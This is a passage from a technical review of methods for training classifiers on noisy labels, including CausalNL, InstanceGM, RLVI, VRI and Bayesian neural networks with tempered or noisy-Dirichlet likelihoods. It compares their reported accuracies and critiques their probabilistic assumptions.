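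Comparing CausalNL with co-teaching alone is the closest thing to an ablation. The table shows the accuracy of both on CIFAR-10 in the original paper and in experiments by Deng and colleagues (2023) and Lin and colleagues (2024).

| Year | Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CausalNL | 81.47 | 77.53 | 67.39 |
| 2021 | Co-teaching | 80.96 | 73.41 | 45.92 |
| 2023 | CausalNL | 86.50 | 79.63 | 64.40 |
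| 2023 | Co-teaching | 86.77 | 80.28 | 55.08 |
| 2024 | CausalNL | 89.76 | 80.97 | 57.93 |
| 2024 | Co-teaching | 89.45 | 81.81 | 52.09 |

In both later sets of experiments, CausalNL and co-teaching were within one percentage point of each other at 20% and 40% noise. CausalNL was still ahead at 50% noise, but in the 2024 experiments its accuracy at that level had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, larger than its lead. Its advantage was clearer on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, where Lin and colleagues measured 90.13% accuracy for CausalNL and 83.99% for co-teaching at 50% noise.

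On CIFAR-10N, which crowd workers labeled, the image model seems to add little. With the noisiest set of labels, about 40% of which are wrong, Lin and colleagues found an accuracy of 78.48% for CausalNL and 79.51% for co-teaching. Deng and colleagues report a much larger gap, 64.50% against 81.84%. However, the five standard deviations they give for CausalNL on CIFAR-10N are identical to five they give for synthetic noise, which suggests a copying error.

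The results for text are more favourable to CausalNL. In *Partial Label Supervision for Agnostic Generative Noisy Label Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that on news articles with 40% instance-dependent noise, CausalNL scores 84.62% on AG News, against 76.52% for co-teaching, and 78.91% on 20 Newsgroups, against 73.76%.

### InstanceGM and the role of DivideMix

In 2023, Garg, Nguyen and colleagues introduced InstanceGM in *Instance-Dependent Noisy Label Learning via Graphical Modelling*. It keeps CausalNL's graph but replaces its reconstruction loss and co-teaching.

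They blamed CausalNL's limited accuracy mostly on co-teaching, which trains only on the examples it selects. They replaced it with DivideMix, which uses every image. Like co-teaching, DivideMix trains two networks so that each can select examples for the other. After a short warm-up on all the labels, it fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the losses of the training examples. It treats the low-loss group as correctly labelled and discards the labels of the other group. It then trains on both groups with semi-supervised learning, replacing the discarded labels with the networks' own predictions.

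Garg and colleagues point to a line of CausalNL's code that uses squared error for reconstruction, although the paper specifies an L1 loss. Squared error corresponds to a Gaussian distribution, which allows pixel values outside 0 to 1, and omitting its normalising constant again makes the weight of the image term arbitrary. InstanceGM uses the continuous Bernoulli distribution, which only allows values within that range. The KL terms need no extra weights when the normalising constant is included.

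Garg and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 50% instance-dependent noise:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CausalNL | 78.63% |
| CausalNL with DivideMix in place of co-teaching | 88.62% |
| DivideMix alone | 93.04% |
| InstanceGM | 95.90% |

The InstanceGM paper's figure for CausalNL is 11 points higher than the one in the CausalNL paper. InstanceGM's ablation has no result for DivideMix by itself, so it appears to show a gain of 10 points from the new classifier and a further 7 from the new reconstruction loss. The paper's main comparison does include DivideMix by itself. Relative to that result, adding CausalNL's variational part lowered accuracy by 4.4 points with the old reconstruction loss and raised it by 2.9 points with the new one. Most of InstanceGM's improvement over CausalNL therefore comes from DivideMix.

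The variational part seems to contribute more when the problem is harder. On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, InstanceGM scored 77.19% and DivideMix 58.61%. Lin and colleagues later found a similar gap on CIFAR-100 (76.64% against 61.54%) and a larger gap on CIFAR-10 than the original paper reported (95.81% against 86.30%). On Red Mini-ImageNet, which contains real labelling errors from web searches, Garg and colleagues report that InstanceGM led by about five to seven points. There was no gain on Clothing1M, where InstanceGM reached 74.40% and DivideMix 74.76%.

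It is doubtful that modelling the noise produces these gains. In Garg and colleagues' published algorithm, the ELBO covers only the examples that DivideMix has classified as clean, so the noise decoder has few label errors to learn from. Reconstructing the images may regularise the classifier, which would be useful but would not support the Bayesian argument about hidden labels. Garg and colleagues do not report results for DivideMix with an image decoder but no noise decoder, which would separate the two explanations.

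### The search for an identifiability proof

Yao and colleagues left a proof of identifiability to future work. T(x) cannot be proved identifiable without further restrictions on the graph. If we replace the noise decoder in any CausalNL model with one that does not depend on y but gives each image the same label probabilities as before, the new model produces exactly the same distribution of images and recorded labels, so unlimited data could not distinguish the two. Later identifiability theorems concern other models.

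Deng and colleagues change the prior on z. They cite a result by Locatello and colleagues that latent variables are not identifiable when their prior is a standard normal, independent of everything else. Their model, ReIDVAE, divides z into content, which depends on y, and style, which does not. The recorded label depends on the image and on z, with no direct arrow from y. The prior on the content is a mixture of Gaussians, for which Kivva and colleagues had proved identifiability results. Those results concern latent variables in general, and ReIDVAE still uses co-teaching to attach class names. In Deng and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ReIDVAE scored 79.08% at 50% noise and 75.27% at 60%, compared with 64.40% and 40.93% for CausalNL. The paper has no ablation to show how much of the improvement comes from the new prior.

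Lin and colleagues' model, CSGN, removes the arrow from x to ỹ. They argue that labelling errors are caused by properties such as the presence of fur, not by pixels. An annotator who labels one furry cat "dog" will probably do the same with another, so the two images should have similar transition matrices. CSGN represents such properties with four latent variables, which depend on the true class and can influence each other. Learned masks select which variables affect the image and which affect the recorded label.

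The conditions for identifying these variables include linear relations among them, with strengths that vary by class, and some examples with known true labels. In practice, a semi-supervised warm-up selects examples that are probably clean, and the classifier then supplies y to the ELBO as if it were observed. This departs from the original Bayesian plan, in which the model infers y from the image and the recorded label together.

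Lin and colleagues replaced the generative models in CausalNL and InstanceGM with their own and left the other settings unchanged. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, accuracy rose from 57.93% to 88.83% for CausalNL, which uses co-teaching, but only from 95.81% to 96.32% for InstanceGM, which uses DivideMix. The choice of generative model therefore mattered much less with DivideMix than with co-teaching. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, their full method, CSGN, scored 94.01%, compared with 93.41% for DivideMix alone.

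*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) gives a theorem for a graph that divides each image into a noise-resistant part, which causes the true label, and a noise-sensitive part. A hidden common cause may affect both the noise-sensitive part and the recorded label. If the algorithm recovers the noise-sensitive part, which is the hard step, the theorem identifies a causal version of T(x), the distribution that recorded labels would have if someone intervened to set the true label. The method also treats the labels of reliable examples as true labels, so y is no longer completely hidden.

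Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, observe that most earlier identifiability results assume the same confusion matrix for every input. Their approach uses labels from several annotators, which CausalNL does not have. Ren's theorem for MIND concerns a different graph from CausalNL's.

### Models without image reconstruction

Several later methods keep the hidden true label but stop generating images. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that image generators restrict the approach to low resolutions, and that poor reconstructions lead to poor estimates of the transition matrix. They replace the image decoder with an approximation computed from the classifier:

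$$p(x\mid y)\approx\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\sum_i q(y\mid x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over the training images, or over the current batch in practice. This takes far less computation, but it gives up the reason for modelling images in the first place. The formula contains only the classifier's outputs, so it cannot add information about the images that the classifier lacks.

They also object to the uniform prior on y and replace it with a different one for each image. It combines the recorded label, a class sampled from the classifier's recent predictions and some random classes, with more random classes when the label looks wrong. This is not a prior in the usual sense, because it includes the recorded label, which the noise model then uses again. The method still reached 90.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, above the 67.39% published for CausalNL but below the results Garg and colleagues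 reported for DivideMix and InstanceGM.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a version with the causal direction reversed, so that x causes y. On CIFAR-10, it scored 92.63% at 20% noise and 89.77% at 50%, almost the same as the version in which y causes x. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, where the version with y as the cause scored 64.00% and the reversed version 61.07%. Since neither version models the pixels, this is only a weak test of CausalNL's causal claim.

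Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Noisy Multilabel Predictions*, consider images that can have several labels. Their model, LSNPC, corrects the predictions of a classifier already trained on noisy labels. A decoder generates the true labels from the image and a latent variable z. The same decoder generates the noisy predictions from a randomly shifted copy of z. The shift follows a Student's t-distribution, whose heavy tails allow for occasional large errors. Because the decoder is shared, the true labels and noisy predictions have the same probabilities when the shift is zero, a restriction that CausalNL does not impose.

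Huang and colleagues take the image as given and do not model its distribution. In their view, a strict Bayesian treatment that reconstructs the image is unnecessary and could divert training from the true labels. They report that LSNPC consistently improves the classifiers it corrects. They also assume access to a small clean validation set, which CausalNL was designed not to need.

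## A hidden clean-or-corrupted indicator for each example

CausalNL and its successors infer which class an example belongs to. A simpler model has one hidden yes-or-no variable per example, which records only whether the label is correct. It needs neither a transition matrix nor an image decoder. The idea comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who described contaminated data as a mixture:

$$\tilde p(z)=(1-\varepsilon)\,p(z)+\varepsilon\,g(z).$$

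Here z is an observation, p is the distribution the modeller wants to learn, g is the distribution that produces the corrupted observations, and ε is the share of observations that are corrupted. *Adaptive Parameter-Free Robust Learning using Latent Bernoulli Variables* (Karakulev, Zachariah and Singh, 2023) uses this mixture as the basis for a method called Robust Learning via Variational Inference (RLVI). The modeller doesn't have to specify g or ε in advance.

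### RLVI's bound and updates

Let t_i be 1 if example i is clean and 0 if it is corrupted, and let p_i be the probability that the classifier gives to the example's recorded label. The cross-entropy loss is then −log p_i. Karakulev and colleagues drop the corrupted examples from the likelihood, which becomes the product of p_i^(t_i) over the dataset. Under the prior, each example is clean with probability 1 − ε. The variational distribution gives each example its own probability w_i of being clean, and the ELBO is

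$$\sum_i\Big[w_i\log p_i-w_i\log\frac{w_i}{1-\varepsilon}-(1-w_i)\log\frac{1-w_i}{\varepsilon}\Big].$$

The first term is a weighted version of the usual objective, and the other two are minus the KL divergence from the variational distribution to the prior. Setting the derivatives with respect to w_i and ε to zero gives

$$w_i=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_i}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_i+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=1-\frac1n\sum_i w_i.$$

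For fixed weights, the best classifier minimises the sum of −w_i log p_i, which is cross-entropy with a weight on each example. The examples are independent once the classifier and ε are fixed, so the formula for w_i is the exact posterior over the indicators under Karakulev and colleagues' likelihood, and their method is ordinary EM. They nevertheless call this posterior intractable.

For neural networks, the algorithm runs as follows:

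1. Hold out a tenth of the training data, with its noisy labels, and set every weight to 1.
2. For each batch, store the losses and take a gradient step in which each example counts in proportion to its weight.
3. After each pass over the data, recompute the weights and ε from the stored losses, alternating between the two formulas.
4. Check accuracy on the held-out noisy labels. Once it falls below the average of its two previous values, assume that the network has begun to memorise.
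5. From then on, set every weight below a threshold to zero. The threshold is the largest value that keeps an estimated error rate within a fixed limit, and it can only rise.

### The constant in the corrupted branch

Dropping a corrupted example from the product is the same as giving it a factor of 1. Summing over the indicator therefore gives each example the likelihood

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p_i+\varepsilon.$$

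In Huber's mixture, ε is multiplied by g, the probability of the recorded label when the example is corrupted. Under symmetric noise, where corrupted labels are drawn uniformly from C classes, g is 1/C and the likelihood is (1 − ε)p_i + ε/C. With RLVI's constant in place of g, the "probabilities" of the ten possible labels add up to 2.8 when ε is 0.2, so they don't form a distribution.

The constant makes a large difference to the weights. The table shows the probability that an example is clean when ε = 0.2 and there are ten classes.

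| Classifier's probability for the recorded label | Clean, with constant 1 (RLVI) | Clean, with constant 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

In the row for 0.10, the classifier does no better than guessing, so it provides no evidence about the label. The probability of "clean" should therefore stay at its prior value of 0.80, as it does with the constant 1/10, but RLVI lowers it to 0.29.

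For a fixed ε, these weights are still exact Bayesian posterior probabilities, but from the random-label model with a corruption rate of 0.71 instead of 0.2. With a hundred classes, the equivalent rate is 0.96. RLVI therefore weights examples as if most labels were random, and its ε is not the corruption rate.

Estimating ε causes a worse problem. Because the probability p_i can't exceed 1, the expression (1 − ε)p_i + ε never falls as ε rises. The likelihood is highest at ε = 1, where every example counts as corrupted and the classifier has no effect. Suppose a classifier gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99 on 800 examples and 0.005 on the other 200. If ε starts at 0.20, RLVI's updates raise it to 0.36, then 0.49, then 0.59, and on towards 1. With a constant of 1/10 instead of 1, they settle at 0.18. If every weight starts at 1, ε starts at zero and stays there. For classification,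 RLVI's estimate of the noise therefore depends on where the iteration starts and when it stops, although Karakulev and colleagues present automatic estimation of ε as the method's main advantage.

The argument doesn't apply to regression, where p_i is a density and can exceed 1, but there the constant makes the weights depend on the units. Recording heights in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100, so every example looks more likely to be corrupted.

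### A robust loss with a Bayesian derivation

Dividing RLVI's likelihood by 1 − ε, which doesn't affect the best classifier for a fixed ε, leaves p_i + ε/(1 − ε). This has the same form as an objective that Figurnov, Struminsky and Vetrov (2016), in *Robust Variational Inference*, introduced without any hidden indicator. They replaced the log evidence of each example, log p, with the "robust evidence" log(ε + p). Ordinary log evidence falls without limit as p approaches zero, so a few inexplicable examples can dominate training, whereas the robust version never falls below log ε. For a model with latent variables z, they derived the bound

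$$\log(\varepsilon+p(x))\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{q(z)}\log\Big[\varepsilon+\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}\Big].$$

For a sampled z, the gradient is the ordinary ELBO gradient multiplied by r/(ε + r), where r is the ratio inside the brackets. This factor is close to 1 for examples that fit the model well and close to 0 for the rest. It corresponds to RLVI's weight, apart from a constant.

Figurnov and colleagues set ε to a multiple of the model's typical evidence rather than treating it as a corruption rate. They tuned the multiple by hand and left a method for inferring ε to future work. Their experiments used noise images, not wrong labels. They added uniformly grey images, which random binarisation turned into noise, to two collections of handwritten characters and trained variational autoencoders on the result. Even when noise images outnumbered real ones by two to one, the robust autoencoder modelled the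 real characters well, while the ordinary one got much worse. The best multiple varied with the dataset and, for one of the two, showed no simple relation to the amount of noise.

In classification, RLVI is best understood as a robust loss of this kind. Its updates follow from its likelihood, but that likelihood isn't a probability model of the labels, so the optimality theorem for the posterior predictive doesn't cover it. That doesn't necessarily make it a bad loss. For an example with p_i = 0.05, the gradient on the recorded class's logit has magnitude 0.95 under cross-entropy, 0.63 under the random-label model and 0.16 under RLVI. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) goes further, without appealing to Bayes' rule, and proposes losses whose gradient vanishes or changes sign for examples that are probably mislabelled.

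### What RLVI achieves, and the role of truncation

Neither constant prevents memorisation. Once a network fits every recorded label, all the losses are near zero and RLVI gives every example the same weight, 1 − ε. Karakulev and colleagues acknowledge this and add the truncation in steps 4 and 5 to deal with it. When they trained without truncation on CIFAR-10 with 45% pair noise, the method identified fewer and fewer of the wrong labels as training went on, and test accuracy was lower than with truncation. The truncation rule uses the posterior weights, but it doesn't follow from the ELBO.

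The full method did well on images with artificial noise. The table gives test accuracy (%) with 45% noise, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and noise | Plain training | Best of five other methods | RLVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 60.22 | 86.33 | 88.69 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 75.03 | 77.82 | 76.96 |
| CIFAR-10, pair | 52.30 | 72.53 | 89.13 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 55.51 | 79.48 | 85.15 |
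| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 42.36 | 62.37 | 64.11 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 39.91 | 39.47 | 55.76 |
| CIFAR-100, pair | 38.94 | 40.94 | 55.77 |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 43.17 | 52.47 | 62.00 |

The other methods were co-teaching, JoCoR, CDR, USDNL and BARE. All except BARE used a training schedule based on the true noise rate, which RLVI wasn't given. RLVI took 10.5 seconds per pass over CIFAR-100, compared with 8.8 for plain training and about 18 for co-teaching and JoCoR, which each train two networks. The comparison leaves out DivideMix, which did far better than co-teaching in Lin and colleagues' tests.

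None of these experiments uses the constant 1/C, so they can't show whether a proper noise model would have done better or worse. When nearly half the labels are wrong, RLVI's tendency to overestimate the chance that a label is wrong may even help. Karakulev and colleagues also trained on Food101, a set of food photographs with real labelling errors, where the rival methods worked best when set to assume that only about 3% of the labels were wrong. RLVI improved on plain training there, but it did best with truncation switched off, which a user with no clean test set would have had no obvious way to know.

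### Wrong labels and difficult examples

RLVI's weight depends on an example only through its loss. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.05 to the recorded labels of both a mislabelled cat and a correctly labelled dog of an unusual breed. Both get a weight of 0.17. The constant 1/C would raise both weights to 0.67, but they would still be equal. With a weight of 0.17, the dog counts about a fifth as much as an ordinary example with p_i = 0.9, so the network learns the breed slowly and the dog's loss stays high.

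Methods for reducing training time use the loss in the opposite way, skipping examples with low loss and keeping those with high loss as more informative. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Loss Values*, found that with noisy labels these methods keep mislabelled examples. They propose following each example's loss over several passes and measuring how closely it tracks the average loss on a clean reference set. The loss on a correctly labelled example tends to fall steadily, even if it starts high, while the loss on a mislabelled one moves erratically. On CIFAR-100N, which contains human labelling errors, this raised the accuracy of one such method from 56.1% to 59.4% with about 30% of examples skipped. The loss history thus contains information that a single value lacks, but using it this way requires some clean labels.

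Treating high loss as a sign of a wrong label hurts accuracy most on rare classes. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, studied skin photographs with eight diagnoses, the most common of which has 54 times as many images as the rarest. They changed 40% of the labels to similar-looking diagnoses and trained a small classifier on features from a fixed, pretrained network. The loss distributions of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 61%. Co-teaching, which trains on low-loss examples, reached an overall accuracy of 68.1% but recognised no cases of the three rarest diagnoses. Its recall averaged over the diagnoses was 35.1%, compared with 53.6% for plain cross-entropy. Co-teaching did not fail this way on a better-balanced set of blood-cell images.

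Li and Wang did better, at 56.7%, by keeping the examples whose recorded label matched a simpler classifier's prediction. Yet when both rules selected the same number of examples, slightly more of the labels selected by low loss were correct, 82.2% against 79.2%. Evidently it matters which correct examples a rule discards, as well as how pure its selection is. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), a method for identifying radio transmitters, judges labels by an example's neighbours instead of its loss. It describes the same dilemma, in which a strict threshold discards correct examples near the class boundaries and a lenient one keeps the errors. It readmits a discarded example if the classifier predicts the recorded label and is either very confident, or moderately confident with the example close to the centre of that class.

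Karakulev and colleagues tested RLVI on image datasets with classes of about equal size, so those results provide little evidence about this danger. Truncation could make it worse, because a correct example with zero weight no longer contributes to training.

### Variational Rectification Inference

A single weight can only raise or lower an example's influence. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives each example a hidden vector v with one entry per class. A sigmoid keeps the entries between 0 and 1, and the method, VRI, multiplies the classifier's logits by them before computing the loss. Suppose the logits are 3 for dog and 0 for cat, and the recorded label is "cat". The loss is 3.05, and its gradient with respect to the dog logit is 0.95. If v multiplies the dog logit by 0.2, the loss falls to 1.04 and the gradient to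 0.13, so the classifier can keep predicting dog.

The ELBO for one example is

$$\mathbb E_{q(v\mid x,\tilde y)}\big[\log p(\tilde y\mid x,v)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(v\mid x,\tilde y)\,\|\,p(v\mid x)\big).$$

One small network, the meta-network, produces q from the image features and the recorded label. Another produces the prior p(v | x) from the features alone. The KL term discourages corrections that depend heavily on the recorded label and keeps the variance of q from shrinking to zero.

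This bound is on the probability of the recorded label and contains no true label, so a model could raise it by fitting the mistakes. VRI learns which corrections are useful from a separate set of clean examples. At each step, it makes a trial update of the classifier with the corrected loss, measures the resulting loss on clean examples, and adjusts the two small networks to reduce that loss. It then makes the actual update to the classifier. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 clean images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and about 14,000 for Clothing1M. They also multiply the KL term by 0.001, so the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the evidence. At test time they discard v and use only the classifier.

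With 40% instance-dependent noise, VRI reached 90.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.17% on CIFAR-100, while the best competitors reached 89.88% and 68.06%. On Clothing1M, VRI scored 75.19% and DivideMix, which doesn't train on the clean images, scored 74.76%. The randomness in v seems to help, since a version that produces a single fixed vector scored 87.01% and 64.92% on the two CIFAR tests. However, Sun and colleagues describe that version as multiplying the features instead of the logits, which may account for some of the difference. Removing only the variational term gives a cleaner comparison, and with one random draw of v per example, it lowered accuracy from 90.20% to 88.23%. These results support random corrections with a penalty, a narrower claim than the Bayesian argument about hidden labels.

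Sun and colleagues also tried VRI without clean data, using the 1,000 training examples with the lowest loss instead. A few classes were heavily overrepresented among these examples, and on CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform noise, accuracy dropped from 88.68% to 74.54%. Choosing the low-loss examples evenly across classes raised it to 87.45%.

### Mixtures for labels written by language models

A modeller can fit a mixture to the classifier's scores, rather than assume a likelihood for corrupted labels, and call one component clean and the other noisy. DivideMix does this with losses. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, apply it to texts in which language models have marked the names of people, places, chemicals and so on. In their model, each word has a hidden clean-or-corrupted indicator. Where the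 classifier disagrees with the recorded label, they fit two Beta distributions to the classifier's confidence and drop the words that probably belong to the noisy component.

Their published rule assigns the low-confidence disagreements to that component and keeps the words on which the classifier confidently contradicts the label. For the dog photograph labelled "cat", Bayes' rule did the opposite, discounting the label more when the classifier was more confident that the photograph showed a dog. The names of the two components are an assumption that fitting the mixture doesn't test.

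Using a single mixture for every kind of error often hurt performance. On medical abstracts, it lowered the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 69.6 with plain cross-entropy to 64.4. In this task, language models miss names, invent them or assign them the wrong type, in proportions that vary with the prompt and the dataset. Restricting the mixture to words that the language model may have missed raised the score on the medical abstracts to 70.7. In one set of labels for Wikipedia text, 64% of the errors were invented names, and restricting the mixture to this kind of error raised the score from 60.2 to 64.8.

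Merdjanovska and colleagues report average improvements of 0.8 to 2.0 points per dataset with the smaller of their two classifiers. These figures are based on the best of six rules for each dataset, as judged on correctly labelled test data. To choose a rule without such data, a user would have to guess which kind of error is most common.

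## Bayesian neural networks trained on corrupted labels

RLVI and most of the earlier methods infer a hidden variable for each example but learn a single set of network weights. A Bayesian neural network usually has no variable for the hidden true label and instead averages its predictions over many settings of the weights. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, suggest that Bayesian frameworks are "naturally suitable for label noise". If averaging over weights protects against wrong labels by itself, a transition matrix is unnecessary.

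### The weight posterior

Let w stand for the weights, and let f_c(x, w) be the probability that the network gives to class c. The posterior over weights is the prior times the probability of every recorded label:

$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(w)\prod_i f_{\tilde y_i}(x_i,w).$$

The prior is usually a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. Nobody can compute the posterior over the weights exactly for a modern network, so researchers approximate it or draw samples from it. A common sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps so that the weights keep moving through the posterior. The prediction for a new image is the average of the sampled networks' predictions.

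Averaging lets us separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as labelling errors, and more data doesn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to tell which network is right. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) uses the standard formula, in which the total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. Suppose two sampled networks each give a 0.5 probability that a photograph shows a dog. The total is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the total is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it is epistemic because the networks disagree.

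The likelihood above treats f as the distribution of the recorded label ỹ. The optimality theorem for the posterior predictive therefore applies to forecasts of ỹ, not of the true label y. With symmetric noise, this need not reduce accuracy. Any protection against label noise has to come from assigning little posterior probability to networks that memorise the errors.

In the earlier example of 1,000 images with 200 flipped labels, a network that has memorised every label assigns each a probability near 1 under the softmax likelihood. A network that has learned only the true classes does best by giving them a probability of 0.8, so it assigns 0.8 to 800 labels and 0.2 to the rest. Its log-likelihood is about 500 lower, or 2.5 per wrong label. For the posterior to favour the second network, the prior has to penalise memorisation by a factor of about 12 for each wrong label. With the correct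 noise model, the factor was only four.

### A likelihood with no noise setting

In regression, a modeller can express beliefs about noise through the variance of the Gaussian likelihood. The smaller the variance, the more closely the fitted curve follows the data points. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, point out that the softmax likelihood has no such setting. Someone who knows that a fifth of the labels are wrong might train the same Bayesian neural network as someone who knows that they are all correct. The network can learn to predict a probability of 0.8 where labels conflict, but the modeller has no direct way to specify in advance how often to expect conflicts.

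To find out what noise level the softmax likelihood implies, Kapoor and colleagues look at one training image and ignore the network. Suppose every vector of C class probabilities is equally likely beforehand. This flat prior is a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1. Observing one label multiplies the density by the probability of that class, which raises the class's parameter from 1 to 2. The mean of a Dirichlet component is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, so the expected probability of the recorded class is

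$$\frac{2}{C+1}.$$

With 100 classes, this is 2/101. After seeing an image's label, the model would still assign only about a 2% probability to a second labeller choosing the same label.

Tempering the likelihood means raising it to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. This has the same effect as observing the label 1/T times, so the recorded class's parameter becomes 1 + 1/T and its expected probability becomes

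$$\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T}=\frac{1+T}{1+CT}.$$

At T = 0.01 with 100 classes, the expected probability is 101/200, or 50.5%.

These percentages don't describe real networks, because a network uses the same weights for every image, so thousands of other dog photographs also affect its prediction for this one. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the prior over weights may make the posterior more or less confident than the formula predicts, and that nobody understands this implied prior well.

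A posterior with T below 1 is called a cold posterior. Strictly, the term means raising both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, but with a Gaussian prior, the extra step only changes the prior's variance. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks often predict better with T below 1, which is a problem for Bayesian theory because T = 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule.

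### The noisy Dirichlet model

Kapoor and colleagues' alternative leaves the label count at one and changes the prior. They give every class a Dirichlet parameter α below 1, which favours probability vectors that put nearly everything on one class, without specifying which. After one label, the recorded class has parameter α + 1 and the others have α, so its expected probability is (1 + α)/(1 + Cα). This is the tempering formula with α in place of T:

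| T or α | Expected probability, 10 classes | Expected probability, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.9% | 1.3% |
| 1 (ordinary softmax) | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.01 | 91.8% | 50.5% |

The model keeps the ordinary softmax likelihood and adds a factor that depends on the training images but not on their labels. Kapoor and colleagues therefore describe it as a valid likelihood with an input-dependent prior. Milios and colleagues introduced the model in 2018 for Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions.

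For numerical stability, the experiments approximate classification as regression on the logits. With α = 0.01, the target is −0.33 for the recorded class and −6.91 for every other class. (The formula printed in the paper misplaces α, so these numbers follow the model's definition.) If a dog is labelled "cat" and the network gives it the logits of a correctly labelled dog, the log density is 36 lower than if the network fitted the wrong label exactly. The difference is 10.5 at α = 0.1 and about 315 at α = 0.000001. A larger α therefore reduces the penalty for contradicting a label, which is desirable when labels are noisy.

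Neither α nor the temperature T is a label flip rate. Setting T = 3 cuts every label's influence on the logits to a third, whether or not the label looks wrong, whereas the hidden-label model discounts a label more when the classifier confidently contradicts it.

The noisy Dirichlet prior is also technically flawed in that its density diverges. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) notes this problem and clips the density to fix it. With a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the clipped prior nearly matches the accuracy of a cold posterior without tempering.

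### Kapoor and colleagues' label-noise experiment

Kapoor and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with several levels of label noise, and drew weights from the posterior with SGLD. For the softmax likelihood, they tried temperatures from 0.00001 to 0.1 in powers of ten, plus 1, 3 and 10. For the noisy Dirichlet model, they tried six values of α from 0.000001 to 0.1. At every noise level on both datasets, the best tempered model and the best noisy Dirichlet model were more accurate than the standard softmax likelihood. On Tiny ImageNet with heavy noise, the noisy Dirichlet model also clearly beat tempering. The best temperature and the best α changed with the amount of noise.

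Kapoor and colleagues plot test accuracy and test log-likelihood for the "best performing" setting at each noise level, and they describe no validation set. The temperature grid includes T = 1, which is the standard likelihood, so the best temperature on the test set can't do worse there than the standard likelihood. The noisy Dirichlet grid doesn't contain the standard model, so its result isn't guaranteed in the same way, but it is still the best of six attempts. In this experiment, information about the amount of noise comes from the choice of T or α, rather than from applying Bayes' rule to the training data as intended.

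A user might be able to make the choice without clean labels. Under symmetric noise, a more accurate classifier also matches more of the noisy validation labels, if its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors. With ten classes and 40% noise, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would match 54.4% of them, and one with an accuracy of 88% would match 53.3%. The better classifier still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.1, so detecting it requires a larger validation set. Under class-dependent noise, the worse classifier can score higher.

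The range of α also casts doubt on whether these gains come from modelling label noise. By the formula above, α = 1 gives the ordinary softmax likelihood, and every value in the grid is smaller, so all six noisy Dirichlet models assume less label noise than softmax does. The best of them still did better than softmax even when many labels were wrong, and this can't be because it assumed more errors. More likely, the standard model was too diffuse, and correcting this helped at every noise level.

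Data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, is one possible reason. Kapoor and colleagues show that with K versions of an image, SGLD in effect raises the likelihood of each version to the power 1/K. If the network's predictions on the versions were unrelated, the label would count only 1/K as much for the original image. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the temperature T that gave the best log-likelihood was 1 for simple flips, 0.01 to 0.1 for random crops, and 0.0001 or below for AugMix, a much more varied scheme. The best temperature depends on the augmentation as well as the labels, so it can't be read as an estimate of the noise rate.

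### Cold posteriors when labels are wrong

CIFAR-10's labels are unusually reliable, and Aitchison (2020) argues in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* that this explains why cooling the posterior helps. Suppose that S people label each image independently and that it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that all S choose "dog" is the probability that one labeller does, raised to the power S, which is a tempered likelihood with T = 1/S. In simulations, the best temperature fell as S rose but didn't equal 1/S exactly, partly because the usual training procedure ignores the images on which the labellers disagreed.

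If cooling works because the labels are reliable, corrupting them should remove the benefit. Aitchison replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with noisy ones and found that the advantage of cold posteriors shrank as the noise increased, then reversed, with temperatures near 1 performing better. Galaxy photographs, each labelled by about 50 volunteers, gave a related result. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the images the volunteers agreed on most, but by only about 20% on a random selection.

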